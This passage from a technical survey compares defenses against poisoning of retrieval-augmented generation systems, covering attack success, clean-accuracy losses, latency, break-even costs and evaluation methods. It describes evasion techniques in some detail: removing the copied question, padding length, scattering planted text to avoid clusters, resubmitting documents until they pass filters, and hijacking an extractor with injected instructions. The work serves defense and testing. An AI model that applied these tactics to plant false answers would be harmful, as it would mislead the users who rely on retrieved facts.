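Suppose there are three cards for Everest and one for Fuji. No other card supports the Fuji card, so S = 0. If removing it changes the answer enough that I = 0.8, then R = 0.8 and the Auditor rejects it. With two Fuji cards, each is supported by one of the other four cards, so S = 0.25. Removing either one leaves the other in place, which might lower I to 0.3. R is then about 0.23, and both cards pass. The formula also gives a high R to an honest page that is the only source on its subject, because no other page supports it and removing it changes the answer a lot.

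Yu and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek-Chat, k = 10 and one poisoned passage per question. The passages came from Confundo, an attack that trains a model to write poisoned text that remains effective after paraphrasing and reranking. SciFact is a set of scientific claims to verify. A language model judged whether each response endorsed the false claim.

| Defense | SciFact | Natural Questions | Average of five sets |
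|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 8.2% | 27.5% |
| TrustRAG | 60.0% | 8.2% | 26.0% |
| RobustRAG | 44.0% | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Most of the evidence comes from SciFact. Each set had about 50 questions, so the undefended attack success rate on Natural Questions represents only about four successful attacks. The SciFact result is also unstable, since the attack success rate against Cordon-MAS was 2.0% with one random seed and 26.5% with another. Cordon-MAS also declined to answer 40% of questions when there was no attack.

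In a separate run on SciFact and Natural Questions, Yu and colleagues told an ordinary RAG model to look for contradictions and ignore suspicious information. This reduced the attack success rate only from 34% to 24%, and the model sometimes endorsed a false claim after noting in its reasoning that the sources conflicted. They argue that a model can't inspect text without being influenced by it, so the answering model should never receive it.

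Their own results suggest that the separation matters less than the checking. When they removed the Auditor, the average attack success rate rose from 6% to 41%, higher than the 27.5% for ordinary RAG in the main test. The two tests are not strictly comparable, since the full system scored 6% in this one and 2.1% in the main one. Turning a passage into a card removes its arguments and tone, but the card can still contain a false claim, such as that Fuji is the highest mountain, so the system still needs a way to reject it.

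The check is weakest when planted documents support one another, in which case false claims got through the whole system 63.3% of the time. Even after Yu and colleagues added a plausibility check based on the model's own knowledge, attacks using five CorruptRAG passages per question on SciFact succeeded 26% of the time. Like RobustRAG, Cordon-MAS therefore depends on the attacker controlling few of the sources.

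The tests covered false claims but not injected instructions. An injected instruction could still hijack the Extractor, although the damage should stay within one document's cards if the Extractor reads each document separately and the program, not the model, records the source. The Extractor should have no tools.

### Which defenses to combine

A web search assistant that only answers questions mainly needs protection against false answers. It can first remove hidden text, one of the measures in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026), a benchmark for web-facing RAG. An injection classifier can then remove the more obvious injected instructions. For short factual answers, the assistant should read pages separately and aggregate the results. For longer answers, ReliabilityRAG keeps more of the content, but the application should then block images and links that could leak data. For product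 reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model convert each review into ratings in fixed categories. A dishonest review can still inflate its own product's ratings, but it can't instruct the assistant to reject a competitor.

Voting helps less in an internal knowledge base, where a subject may have only one page. Cordon-MAS could wrongly reject that page for lack of support. The operator should rely first on edit permissions, version history and approval of important pages. Xu and colleagues note that neither injection detection nor model training keeps poison out of a collection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider injection a low risk in purely internal documents, partly because the company can probably identify the employee responsible, but they suggest a classifier for collections too large to check by hand. A classifier won't catch a false policy written by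 an employee, and the query-time filters that Kumar and Sahaym study aren't meant to catch fluent falsehoods from legitimate sources either. A classifier is more useful on customer feedback and imported files, which need a lower trust label than official pages.

An agent with tools should fix its plan before it reads anything untrusted, read that material with a quarantined model, and check trust labels before each consequential tool call. These measures protect its actions, but it still needs a retrieval defense to protect the facts it uses. If it has to pay a supplier, for example, it should take the account number from an approved record, not from whichever page ranks first. If there is no approved record, it can compare answers from several independent sources and ask the user to confirm the result. Notes it saves to memory from untrusted pages should also be labeled untrusted.

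## What the defenses cost in accuracy and time

A defense runs on every query, but attackers poison the results for only some of them. The defense can still make answers to the other queries worse, and it nearly always makes them slower.

### Where the accuracy goes

Filters do the most harm when they remove the passages that contain the answer. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this with a filter that retrieves ten passages, drops near-identical ones and then removes the most suspicious group of at least three similar passages. With no poison in the collection, their system answered 90% of questions correctly. Adding near-identical copies of correct passages didn't change accuracy, because most of the dropped passages were spare copies. Adding paraphrases of correct passages lowered accuracy to 72%, because they formed the kind of tight group that the filter removes,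 and it discarded 36% of the harmless passages. Such paraphrases are normally a sign that a collection covers a topic well.

A standard test can miss this kind of damage if its questions don't depend on the removed documents. *CleanBase* (2026) describes a more direct test that samples 500 harmless documents that detectors wrongly flagged and uses questions generated from them. The paper also reports that TrustRAG often discards highly relevant harmless documents, which is consistent with TrustRAG's heavy losses on invented news events.

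Combining separate answers also loses information, especially when the system reduces them to keywords. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, Mistral-7B's biographies scored 78.4 out of 100 without a defense. The score fell by about 14 points with RobustRAG's keyword method and by about seven with its decoding method at the lower threshold.

Isolation reduces accuracy most on questions that combine facts from two passages. In tests by Quan and colleagues with no attack, RobustRAG lowered accuracy on HotpotQA from 73% to 57% with Mistral-7B, from 76% to 55% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 71% to 55% with Qwen-2.5-7B. Discarding half of the passages, as their own RAGSentinel does, lowered accuracy with Llama from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO, but did not lower it with Mistral on MS-MARCO. Each result comes from 100 questions, so small differences mean little. RobustRAG with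 Llama even scored higher on HotpotQA under attack (64%) than without one (55%).

Some defenses lose accuracy by declining to answer. Cordon-MAS declined 40% of questions when there was no attack. A system that declined every question would have an attack success rate of zero, so *PRA-RAG* defines the goal as the lowest attack success rate that keeps accuracy above a chosen minimum. Accuracy scores usually count a refusal the same as a wrong answer, but a user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere.

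### Clean accuracy on the same questions

Shen and colleagues made the fairest comparison by running five systems on the same search results, with no attack and k = 10. The table shows accuracy for questions and a score out of 100 for biographies.

| Model and task | No defense | RobustRAG (keyword) | ReliabilityRAG | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA | 77 | 71 | 76 | 68 | 60 |
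| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 66.6 | 60.4 | 66 | 54.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini, biographies | 81 | 61.2 | 80.1 | 61.9 | 59.1 |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 64 | 56 | 70 | 70 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 56.2 | 46.4 | 60 | 64 | 56.2 |
| Mistral-7B, biographies | 72.9 | 58.6 | 73.5 | 68.4 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RealtimeQA | 64 | 65 | 70 | 66 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Natural Questions | 58.4 | 51.4 | 60.2 | 60.2 | 62.2 |
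| Llama-3.2-3B, biographies | 72.6 | 56 | 73 | 71.3 | 62.7 |

With GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG lowered scores by about 20 points on biographies and six on short questions. ReliabilityRAG, which keeps the full text of the passages it selects, lowered them by one point or less.

Several defenses scored higher than the undefended system. ReliabilityRAG did so on all three tasks with both Mistral and Llama, by as much as six points on RealtimeQA. InstructRAG raised scores on both sets of short questions with those two models, AstuteRAG did the same with Llama, and RobustRAG gained one point with Llama on RealtimeQA. RealtimeQA has only 100 questions, so a six-point gain is six questions, while Natural Questions has 500.

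Most search results don't contain the answer. ReliabilityRAG can improve accuracy by removing many of these, which leaves the model less irrelevant text to read. GPT-4o-mini may already be good at ignoring such text, which would explain why its accuracy didn't improve at k = 10.

With 50 passages, the sampling version of ReliabilityRAG had higher clean accuracy than the undefended system in all nine cases. For instance, GPT-4o-mini scored 77% on RealtimeQA with the defense and 71% without it. But the undefended model also scored 77% with ten passages, so the operator could get the same clean accuracy by retrieving fewer passages.

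RobustRAG's keyword method raised Mistral's clean accuracy on RealtimeQA from 69% to 71% in its designers' own tests, but Shen and colleagues saw it fall from 64% to 56%. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each response instead of searching it for the right answer.

For agent memory, *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defenses on harmless traffic and found no detectable loss of accuracy, though the test could have missed losses smaller than about 2.4 to 4.6 points. Two of the defenses, sanitization and provenance checks, never acted, so the result is little evidence of how they affect accuracy when they do. A third, a reranker, dropped 2.2% of the memories it evaluated and left 14.9% of questions with no memory. Of 50 dropped memories that the researchers checked by hand, only two should have been dropped.

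An earlier version of the study attributed a 4.4-point loss to the reranker, but about two-thirds of that loss arose because the reranker condition ran on a different model from the others. Operators measuring a defense's effect on accuracy or time should change only the defense between runs.

### Minority views and new corrections

Voting favors the answer most pages give, even when those pages are out of date. Suppose seven retrieved pages give a drug's maximum daily dose, the regulator lowers it, and only one page is updated. RobustRAG's keyword threshold is 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so it drops the new dose, which appears in only one answer. Once a second page is updated, RobustRAG passes both doses to the final model call, but not the number of pages supporting each. ReliabilityRAG keeps the old dose until four of the seven pages have been updated.

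A defense can't tell from a new page's text alone whether the page is a real correction or a poisoned one. Kumar and Sahaym point out that CorruptRAG's passages use phrases such as "the latest data confirms", and a real correction might use the same words. Dates on pages don't help much either. Xiang and colleagues ignore timestamps and search rank because attackers can manipulate both.

An operator who controls the collection can avoid the vote by removing superseded versions from the index and relying on the date the server recorded when it ingested each document. On the web, the system could treat the regulator's page as decisive for doses, no matter how many other pages disagree. This protects new corrections only as well as the operator protects that source.

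Some questions have more than one good answer. A vote on the world's tallest mountain would discard a page that names Mauna Kea, even though Mauna Kea is the tallest when measured from its base. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their method returns the view of the highest-ranked pages. They suggest looking for several large groups of consistent pages, then summarizing each view or asking the user what they meant. An attacker with enough pages to form a large group could add a false answer to such a summary, but the true answer would still appear beside it.

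### Larger groups for better answers

Reading passages in groups of three restored the clean accuracy that Mistral had lost on RealtimeQA with RobustRAG's decoding method, but certified accuracy fell as groups grew. In majority voting on multiple-choice questions with one poisoned passage among ten, for example, an answer can be certified only if it leads the runner-up by at least two votes among the unpoisoned groups. Larger groups mean fewer votes, which makes that margin harder to reach.

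| Passages per group | Groups | Groups without the poisoned passage | When a certificate is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | With a lead of two or more |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | With a lead of two or more |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | If at least two agree and none disagrees |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | Only if both agree |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | Never |

Groups of three are therefore a reasonable choice for an operator who expects at most one poisoned passage and whose sources mostly agree. The guarantee does not hold for groups of five.

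### Model calls and waiting time

The time a defense takes depends mainly on how many times it runs a language model. The table shows the work for one query with ten passages unless otherwise stated.

| Defense | Calls to the answering model | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None |
| Clustering filter, such as GuardRAG | 1 | Embedding and grouping the passages |
| RAGSentinel | 1 | 11 passes through a second model |
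| RobustRAG, keyword | 11 | Extracting keywords |
| RobustRAG, decoding | 10, run in parallel | Adding probabilities at each token |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11 | Up to 45 contradiction tests |
| ReliabilityRAG, sampling from 50 passages | 21 | Up to 190 contradiction tests |
| Leaving out one passage at a time (the 2026 RAGuard) | 11 | Comparing the answers |

Ten calls take less than ten times as long, because each one reads a single passage and a graphics processor can run them together. Xiang and colleagues timed RobustRAG with Mistral-7B and ten passages on one Nvidia A100, and found that the running time depended heavily on the number of worked examples in the prompt.

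| Task | No defense | Keyword | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, one example | 0.44 s | 1.22 s (2.77×) | 0.51 s (1.16×) |
| RealtimeQA, four examples | 0.46 s | 1.68 s (3.65×) | 1.32 s (2.87×) |
| Biographies, one example | 7.69 s | 14.90 s (1.94×) | 9.62 s (1.25×) |

Prompting the model separately for each passage repeats the instructions and examples every time. If these take 400 tokens and each passage takes 100, one prompt containing ten passages uses 1,400 tokens, while ten separate prompts use 5,000. With 50 tokens of instructions and no examples, the totals would be 1,050 and 1,500. Xiang and colleagues suggest training the model to work without examples, or having the software process the shared text only once.

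The relative slowdown is larger in other set-ups. Quan and colleagues measured 3.15 seconds per Natural Questions query for RobustRAG, 6.4 times the 0.49 seconds without a defense. RAGSentinel took 0.99 seconds, AstuteRAG 2.29 and TrustRAG 2.80.

ReliabilityRAG took a median of 0.61 seconds with Mistral and ten passages, compared with 0.17 seconds without a defense. The contradiction tests took only 0.03 seconds of that, and finding the largest group of consistent passages took less than 0.001. With 50 passages, the sampling version took 1.32 seconds, compared with 0.25 without a defense. The stages that Shen and colleagues list add up to only half of the 1.32 seconds, so better software might reduce the total considerably. They also suggest using a smaller model to read the separate passages, but it might miss subtler attacks.

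Filters vary widely in speed. On a desktop processor with no graphics card, Kumar and Sahaym measured 0.4 milliseconds per query for a duplicate check, 19 for RAGDefender and 125 for TrustRAG's clustering stage. The perplexity filter took about half a second, and Kumar and Sahaym's version of the contradiction filter, which compares whole documents, took 7.3 seconds.

Retrieval defenses mostly use the embedding model, which is usually much smaller than the model that writes the answer. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that RAGMask therefore needs less computation than defenses that call a language model several times. This holds for small retrievers. Running a 110-million-parameter retriever 400 times on 200-token documents takes about as much arithmetic as a 7-billion-parameter model needs to read 1,250 tokens, assuming the usual two operations per parameter per token. With an 8-billion-parameter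 retriever, the same runs would take as much arithmetic as the 7-billion-parameter model needs to read about 91,000 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues list ways to speed up the check that leaves out one passage at a time. The system can run the calls as one batch, stop once a passage scores far above the threshold, or test only a random half of the passages. They haven't yet measured how much accuracy the last option loses, and a lone poisoned passage would go untested about half the time. They also suggest running the check only on high-stakes queries or those where the model has low confidence. Low confidence is the less reliable trigger, because a persuasive false passage may make the model confident in a wrong answer.

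### How often attacks must happen for a defense to pay

Let f be the share of queries with poisoned results, D the reduction in the attack success rate, and P the cost of a poisoned answer. On clean queries, let L be the share of correct answers that the defense loses and W the cost of losing one. If the defense adds c to the cost of computing each answer, it pays when

f × D × P > (1 − f) × L × W + c

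and the break-even attack frequency is

f* = (L × W + c) / (D × P + L × W)

Suppose a defense for a shopping assistant reduces attack success from 60% to 10%, so D is 0.5. It also loses six points of clean accuracy, as RobustRAG did with GPT-4o-mini on short questions. Assume a poisoned answer costs $20 because the customer buys a worse product, a lost answer costs $2, and the extra computing costs one cent per query.

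If attackers have poisoned the results for 10 of 1,000 queries, the defense prevents five poisoned answers, which saves $100. But it also loses 59 correct answers on the other 990 queries, which costs about $119, and uses $10 of computing, so the operator ends up about $29 worse off. The defense breaks even at about 13 poisoned queries, and at 20 it saves the operator about $72 overall.

The table compares this with a medical system, again using invented costs. The last column assumes that the defense lowers accuracy by one point when there is no attack, close to ReliabilityRAG's loss with GPT-4o-mini, and leaves the reduction in attack success unchanged.

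| System | Cost of a poisoned answer | Cost of a lost answer | Break-even attacks per 1,000 queries, six-point loss | Break-even attacks per 1,000 queries, one-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping assistant | $20 | $2 | 13 | 3 |
| Medical system, lost answers become refusals | $1,000 | $5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Medical system, lost answers become wrong answers | $1,000 | $500 | 57 | 10 |

High stakes alone don't justify a defense, because the defense can make the system lose correct answers. If a medical system declines to answer in those cases and a clinician then looks up the dose, the defense is worthwhile even if attacks are very rare. If the system gives a wrong dose instead, the defense causes many accidental errors to prevent a few deliberate ones, and it is worthwhile only if attacks are more than four times as common as in the shopping example. A medical operator should therefore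 choose a defense that declines when evidence is weak, or one that loses almost no accuracy when there is no attack.

Operators rarely know f, and it varies between subjects. Suppose all ten poisoned queries in the first shopping example are among 50 about one brand. Running the defense only on those 50 would still save $100 and would cost about $5 in lost answers and computing. The defense would be well worth running on that brand, even though it loses money when run on all queries.

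Kumar and Sahaym apply similar reasoning to single passages. If missing a poisoned passage costs ρ times as much as blocking a harmless one, a filter should block any passage whose probability of being poisoned is at least

1 / (1 + ρ)

The rule sets the threshold at 50% when a miss counts as much as a false alarm, 9% when it counts ten times as much and 5% when it counts 20 times as much. It requires accurate probabilities, which the paper's own filter didn't reliably produce. In 12 of 26 test conditions, using the rule's threshold changed no decisions. Many scores were close to 0 or 1, where moving the threshold has no effect.

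The rule also applies the same penalty for blocking any harmless passage. In practice, blocking one of six pages about Everest has almost no effect on the answer, while blocking the only page on the travel policy leaves the system without the information it needs.

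## Testing a defense before relying on it

The break-even calculation uses two numbers that an operator has to measure: how far a defense reduces attack success and how much clean accuracy it loses. Published figures are a poor substitute because they depend on the collection, the model and the attack. Some of them also reflect the way the researchers wrote the poison more than anything the defense can do. A sound test has five steps:

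1. Fix the threat model, including the largest number of poisoned passages per question.
2. Write several kinds of poison, so that no one feature of the text gives it away.
3. Save four answers to each question: with and without poison, and with and without the defense.
4. Count the poisoned passages that the defense misses and the harmless ones it removes, at the threshold the live system will use.
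5. Repeat the test with an attacker who knows the defense.

### Fixing the conditions

The operator should choose the maximum number of poisoned passages before seeing any results, then test every number up to that limit, because a defense can work well at one number and fail completely at another. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that looks for a large gap in the retrieval scores of the top five passages and declines to answer if it finds one. They set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary HotpotQA queries. The detector stopped 59 of the 60 responses that contained the attacker's answer when there was one poisoned passage, but none of 96 when there were five.

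A lone poisoned passage presumably scores well above the honest ones, while five poisoned passages fill the list and score about the same as each other. Loosening the threshold doesn't fix this, since the detector stopped at most four of the 96 even when it was allowed to flag 20% of ordinary queries. TrustRAG's clustering stage, by contrast, handles several similar passages well and a single one badly. A test with only one poisoned passage would therefore rank these two defenses in the opposite order from a test with only five.

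The test should also use the live system's retriever, index and number of retrieved passages (k). Fast indexes search only part of the collection and can miss clean passages. At the fastest setting Mohanty and colleagues measured, their Natural Questions index returned 72% of the passages that an exact search would rank in the top five, compared with 98% at the setting they adopted. By their formula, which assumes that nothing replaces the missing clean passages, the fastest setting raises a single poisoned passage's share of the results from 20% to about 26%.

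Ten questions are far too few to test a defense. When Mohanty and colleagues repeated a ten-question pilot on identical inputs, each of its three results changed by ten percentage points. With 100 questions, repeated runs differed by only two or three points. But repeating the same 100 questions doesn't show how much the results would vary with different questions. If no attack succeeds on 100 questions, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

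### Poison that doesn't give itself away

PoisonedRAG's released code puts the target question, word for word, at the start of every poisoned passage. Ordinary documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can do well by looking for it. In October 2026, Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses for this problem. Eight verifiably used poison that contained the question. Another five used poison with an unusual length or repeated text, two used poison without the question, and the published details of the remaining six were not enough to tell.

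PoisonedRAG's data files contain only the false claims, and its code adds the questions later, which researchers can easily overlook. Two teams that both say they tested PoisonedRAG may therefore have tested different text.

Kumar and Sahaym tested how much the target question matters by deleting it from the original PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions and changing nothing else. The miss rate of RAGuard, Cheng and colleagues' filter, which measures perplexity and similarity to the query, rose from 0.191 to 0.763. RAGuard removed about 6% of harmless passages in both cases. The edit barely hurt the attacker, since the retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their target questions.

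This result shows that their copy of RAGuard depended heavily on the question. It is weaker evidence about the original, for which Cheng and colleagues reported a miss rate of 3.8% on Natural Questions. The retest was also small, with 40 evaluation questions per collection, four collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, one small retriever and no reranker. Kumar and Sahaym set the thresholds from at most 200 clean passages.

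Filters that compare passages with one another lost much less. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code of two such filters on ten candidates per question, five of them poisoned. With the question deleted, TrustRAG's first stage removed 98.0% of poisoned passages, down from 99.6%, and RAGDefender removed 83.0%, down from 88.4%. Both filters look for groups of similar passages, and the five poisoned passages for each question still resembled one another. The test therefore gives little evidence of how either filter would handle five dissimilar poisoned passages or a single one.

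Before running any defense, an operator can check the poison with two measurements that Kumar and Sahaym propose:

- Containment is the share of poisoned passages that contain the target question word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
- Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose word count falls within the middle 90% for the clean collection.

In Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection, every poisoned passage contained the question and none had an ordinary length. Four of the eight scoring systems they compared caught all the poison there, but so did a rule that looked only at length, and that rule removed no harmless passages. If a filter does no better than such a rule, the test does not show that it can detect anything other than length. When Kumar and Sahaym gave the poisoned medical passages ordinary lengths without changing their claims, TrustRAG's first stage went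 from missing none of them to missing about 80%.

The two measurements serve only as a warning. They predicted reasonably well which collections would give near-perfect results, but their predictions were in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defense. Poisoned documents can also have a telltale feature that neither measures.

A good test set varies what the poison does as well as how it looks. The RAG Security Bench (RSB; Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a useful starting point. It runs 13 attacks against seven defenses: seven try to produce a particular false answer, three make the system refuse particular questions, and three make it refuse any question that contains a trigger. The main tests use GPT-4o-mini, k = 5 and 100 questions for each type of attack.

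Testing all three types matters because some defenses, such as InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, prevent refusals much better than they prevent false answers. However, RSB's attacks are fixed and weren't designed to beat these seven defenses. A low attack success rate in the benchmark therefore shows that a defense can resist known attacks, but doesn't show that it would resist attacks designed to get past it.

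### Four answers to each question

An attack success rate can hide harm caused by the defense. One of the RSB attacks, Phantom, is meant to make the system refuse questions that contain a trigger. Its success rate was 0% against the undefended system, 30% when the system paraphrased the question as a defense, and 14% with RobustRAG. These refusals may have come from the defenses rather than the poison. Running the defended system on a clean collection would show which caused them.

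Dahal and Xiong built a test procedure around this comparison. For each question they save four answers from the same model with the same settings:

| | No defense | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean passages** | What the system normally says | What the defense changes when there is no attack |
| **Poisoned passages** | What the attack achieves | What remains of the attack, plus any new errors |

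Comparing the two answers in the bottom row shows how many attacks the defense prevented and how many it introduced, meaning cases where the attacker's answer appeared only after the defense was switched on. The change in the total is

attacks without defense − attacks with defense = prevented − introduced

Researchers tested an adapted version of TrustRAG with Llama 3 8B on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one poisoned passage among five. Without a defense, 60 responses contained the attacker's answer. TrustRAG removed that answer from 20 of them but added it to 20 that had not contained it, so the total was still 60. Counting only the prevented attacks would have made TrustRAG appear to stop a third of the attacks that succeeded without it.

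Measuring only the increase caused by poisoning can also make a defense look better than it is. With no poison, the attacker's answer appeared in 17 responses without TrustRAG and 29 with it. With poison, it appeared in 60 responses in both cases. The increase was therefore 43 responses without TrustRAG and 31 with it, and this 12-response difference comes entirely from TrustRAG's worse results on clean passages.

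These figures count any response that contains the attacker's answer as a successful attack, and TrustRAG tends to write long responses that discuss the conflicting sources. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 pairs of responses in which TrustRAG had changed the result. They found that TrustRAG had prevented 16 of the 20 attacks it seemed to prevent, and that only six of the 20 attacks it seemed to cause had succeeded. In the other 14, the response mentioned the attacker's answer but questioned or rejected it.

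They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response endorsed the attacker's answer. The table shows both counts out of 100, first without a defense and then with TrustRAG.

| Question set and number of poisoned passages | Contains the attacker's answer | Endorses the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 | 60 → 60 | 35 → 11 |
| HotpotQA, 5 | 96 → 32 | 77 → 9 |
| Natural Questions, 1 | 64 → 46 | 42 → 7 |
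| Natural Questions, 5 | 92 → 14 | 59 → 2 |

In the first row, TrustRAG goes from useless to very effective without any change in the responses. The judge was unsure about nine undefended responses and ten defended ones. Even if all ten defended ones endorsed the attacker's answer and none of the nine undefended ones did, endorsements would still have fallen from 35 to 21.

The judge model was fairly reliable when it gave a definite verdict. In a check of 95 responses, chosen to include many difficult ones, it gave a definite verdict on 69, and 64 of those verdicts matched the human reader's. An operator who uses a judge model should report its uncertain verdicts separately and check a sample by hand.

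A defense can reduce endorsements without producing more correct answers. The judge could not classify TrustRAG's response as correct or incorrect on 147 of 200 clean HotpotQA questions. The experiment shows that the model rarely endorsed a planted claim with this version of TrustRAG, but not how often users would get a usable answer.

The same procedure showed that one defense did harm. Dahal and Xiong added to the prompt a warning that some evidence might be unreliable. With one poisoned passage, endorsements rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. *DisarmRAG*, by contrast, reports that attack success fell sharply when the prompt instructed the model to scrutinize its sources. The wording and the models differed, so an operator has to test a warning on the model it will be used with.

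The tester can also confirm that the poison caused the false answer by removing the poisoned passages, leaving the others in the same order and asking the question again. In the HotpotQA test with one poisoned passage and no defense, 46 responses contained the attacker's answer only when the poison was present, and removing the poison eliminated that answer from 45 of them.

### Misses and false positives at the threshold in use

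Twelve of the 21 evaluations Kumar and Sahaym surveyed did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold they used. A low miss rate means little without that figure, because a defense can miss few malicious documents by flagging most documents, including the harmless ones.

The first stage of TrustRAG shows how much the missing number can matter. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version of that stage on four collections, using the same fixed cutoffs and the standard PoisonedRAG attack.

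| Collection | Poisoned passages missed | Harmless passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| General (Natural Questions) | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| Medical | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Financial | 0.9% | 66.5% |
| Legal | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The filter misses almost no malicious passages in any collection, but it removed two-thirds of the harmless passages from the financial collection, perhaps because passages from financial reports resemble each other. A bank can therefore learn very little from a false-positive rate measured on encyclopedia articles.

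A filter can also achieve a high removal rate by discarding every passage. When Kumar and Sahaym gave TrustRAG's released filter only the top five passages, all five were poisoned for 86 of 100 questions. The filter removed 99% of the poison, but for 84 questions it left the model with no passages. Returning nothing is better than passing on the poison, but it doesn't show that the filter can separate poisoned passages from harmless ones.

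Some researchers report AUROC instead of results at a threshold. AUROC is the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen poisoned passage a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose harmless passages score 0.1, familiar poison scores 0.9, and the filter removes passages that score above 0.5. If a new kind of poison scores 0.3, AUROC is still 1 because all the poison scores higher than the harmless passages, but the filter misses all of the new poison.

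The filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves had an AUROC of 0.953 on medical poison padded to an ordinary length, but at its working threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. Resetting the threshold to remove 5% of harmless passages would have cut the misses to 32.1%. When they changed both the length and the copied question, AUROC fell to 0.503, about what chance would give, so no threshold could have helped.

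The same distinction applies to negative results. In the RSB tests, a perplexity filter changed the success rates of the seven false-answer attacks by at most two points. One of the seven was the version of PoisonedRAG that optimizes its text with HotFlip, which usually produces high-perplexity text. The filter was ineffective as configured, but its threshold may have been too lenient, so perplexity could still help detect this attack.

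Operators should set thresholds using clean passages retrieved for ordinary queries, then keep them fixed while testing attacks. Adjusting a threshold after seeing the poisoned passages fits the filter to those passages. The clean sample also needs to be large. A threshold meant to remove 1% of clean passages depends on only the two highest scores in a sample of 200, so one odd passage can move it a lot. It depends on about 20 scores in a sample of 2,000.

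### An attacker who knows the defense

Every result so far that uses a standard attack assumes the attacker hasn't looked at the defense. Mohanty and colleagues show that this assumption can be misleading. Their system, TriShieldRAG, screens documents on arrival, then applies trust scoring and a panel of models. In a test on the full Natural Questions collection, with five poisoned passages for each of 100 questions and k = 5, it cut attack success from 79% to 1%.

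Nearly all of this came from one check in the first stage, which gives a document a suspicion score of 0.5 if it contains the question word for word. The threshold for blocking was also 0.5, so every poisoned document scored exactly enough to be blocked. When Mohanty and colleagues left out the copied question and gave the documents ordinary titles, with the false claims unchanged, the first stage blocked none of the 500 documents.

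| Question set and attack | No defense | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, standard | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, standard | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, adapted | 86% | 85% |

Against the undefended Natural Questions system, the adapted attack succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 79% for the original attack. The fair comparison is therefore between that 56% and the adapted attack's 62% success rate against TriShieldRAG, so the defense gave no protection. Mohanty and colleagues say it was actively harmful on Natural Questions, and the six-point difference persisted across repeated runs. But all the runs used the same 100 questions, and there was no such difference on HotpotQA, so the harm may be specific to those questions.

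The test doesn't show the worst case, because the attacker made two simple changes and didn't optimize anything. It also doesn't show that a repaired first stage would fail, since one of that stage's three detectors never worked in the released code. The attacker planted five passages for five places, so the test gives little evidence about an attacker who can plant only one.

Mohanty and colleagues point out that this pattern also appeared in older research on fooling machine-learning systems. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke ten published detection methods by designing attacks for each one. Later teams did the same to most of nine other defenses, and then to thirteen more.

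An adaptive test needs its own checks. Before measuring attack success, Mohanty and colleagues ran every adapted document through the first stage and stopped the experiment unless all passed. Otherwise, a failed evasion could look like a strong defense. Kumar and Sahaym also require that the retriever still return the document and that the false claim survive the edits. In one of their medical tests, their trained filter missed 100% of the retrieved poison, but the retriever returned only 18% of the poison they had planted. Counting only the filter's misses would have made the attack look more than five times as successful as it was.

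The simulated attacker should also get any feedback available to a real one. Someone who can query the live system may be able to tell whether a planted document reached the model, then revise it and try again. Kumar and Sahaym simulated this on Natural Questions, allowing up to 500 attempts per document, and 97.7% of the documents got past their own filter. They then tested the same documents against the other filters without revising them further. An attacker who targeted each of those filters directly would probably do better, so these results show only the minimum damage.

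CamoDocs, an attack by Jung and colleagues, targets whole families of filters. It avoids copying the question and mixes false text with harmless text so that the planted documents don't form a tight cluster. The attacker has no access to the internals of the retriever or the answering model. Jung and colleagues planted ten documents per question and tested 1,000 questions from each set. The table shows attack success on HotpotQA.

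| Defense | GPT-5.4-mini: PoisonedRAG | GPT-5.4-mini: CamoDocs | Claude Haiku 4.5: PoisonedRAG | Claude Haiku 4.5: CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the copied question | 9% | 76% | 2% | 72% |
| Answer from groups and vote | 60% | 69% | 57% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 52% | 61% | 47% | 56% |
| Remove outlying embeddings | 62% | 76% | 61% | 72% |
| Language-model filter | 63% | 70% | 65% | 68% |
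| Reranking | 61% | 57% | 63% | 45% |
| TrustRAG | 6% | 24% | 4% | 8% |

In the first row, as with TriShieldRAG, a check that nearly eliminated one attack did almost nothing against another. TrustRAG resisted the attacks best, although CamoDocs quadrupled the attack success rate with GPT-5.4-mini. TrustRAG's low attack success rates still have to be weighed against the accuracy it lost on invented news events.

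In both attacks, the attacker controlled at least half of the retrieved passages, which RobustRAG's guarantee does not cover. A test within the guarantee's limits would have to plant far fewer documents.

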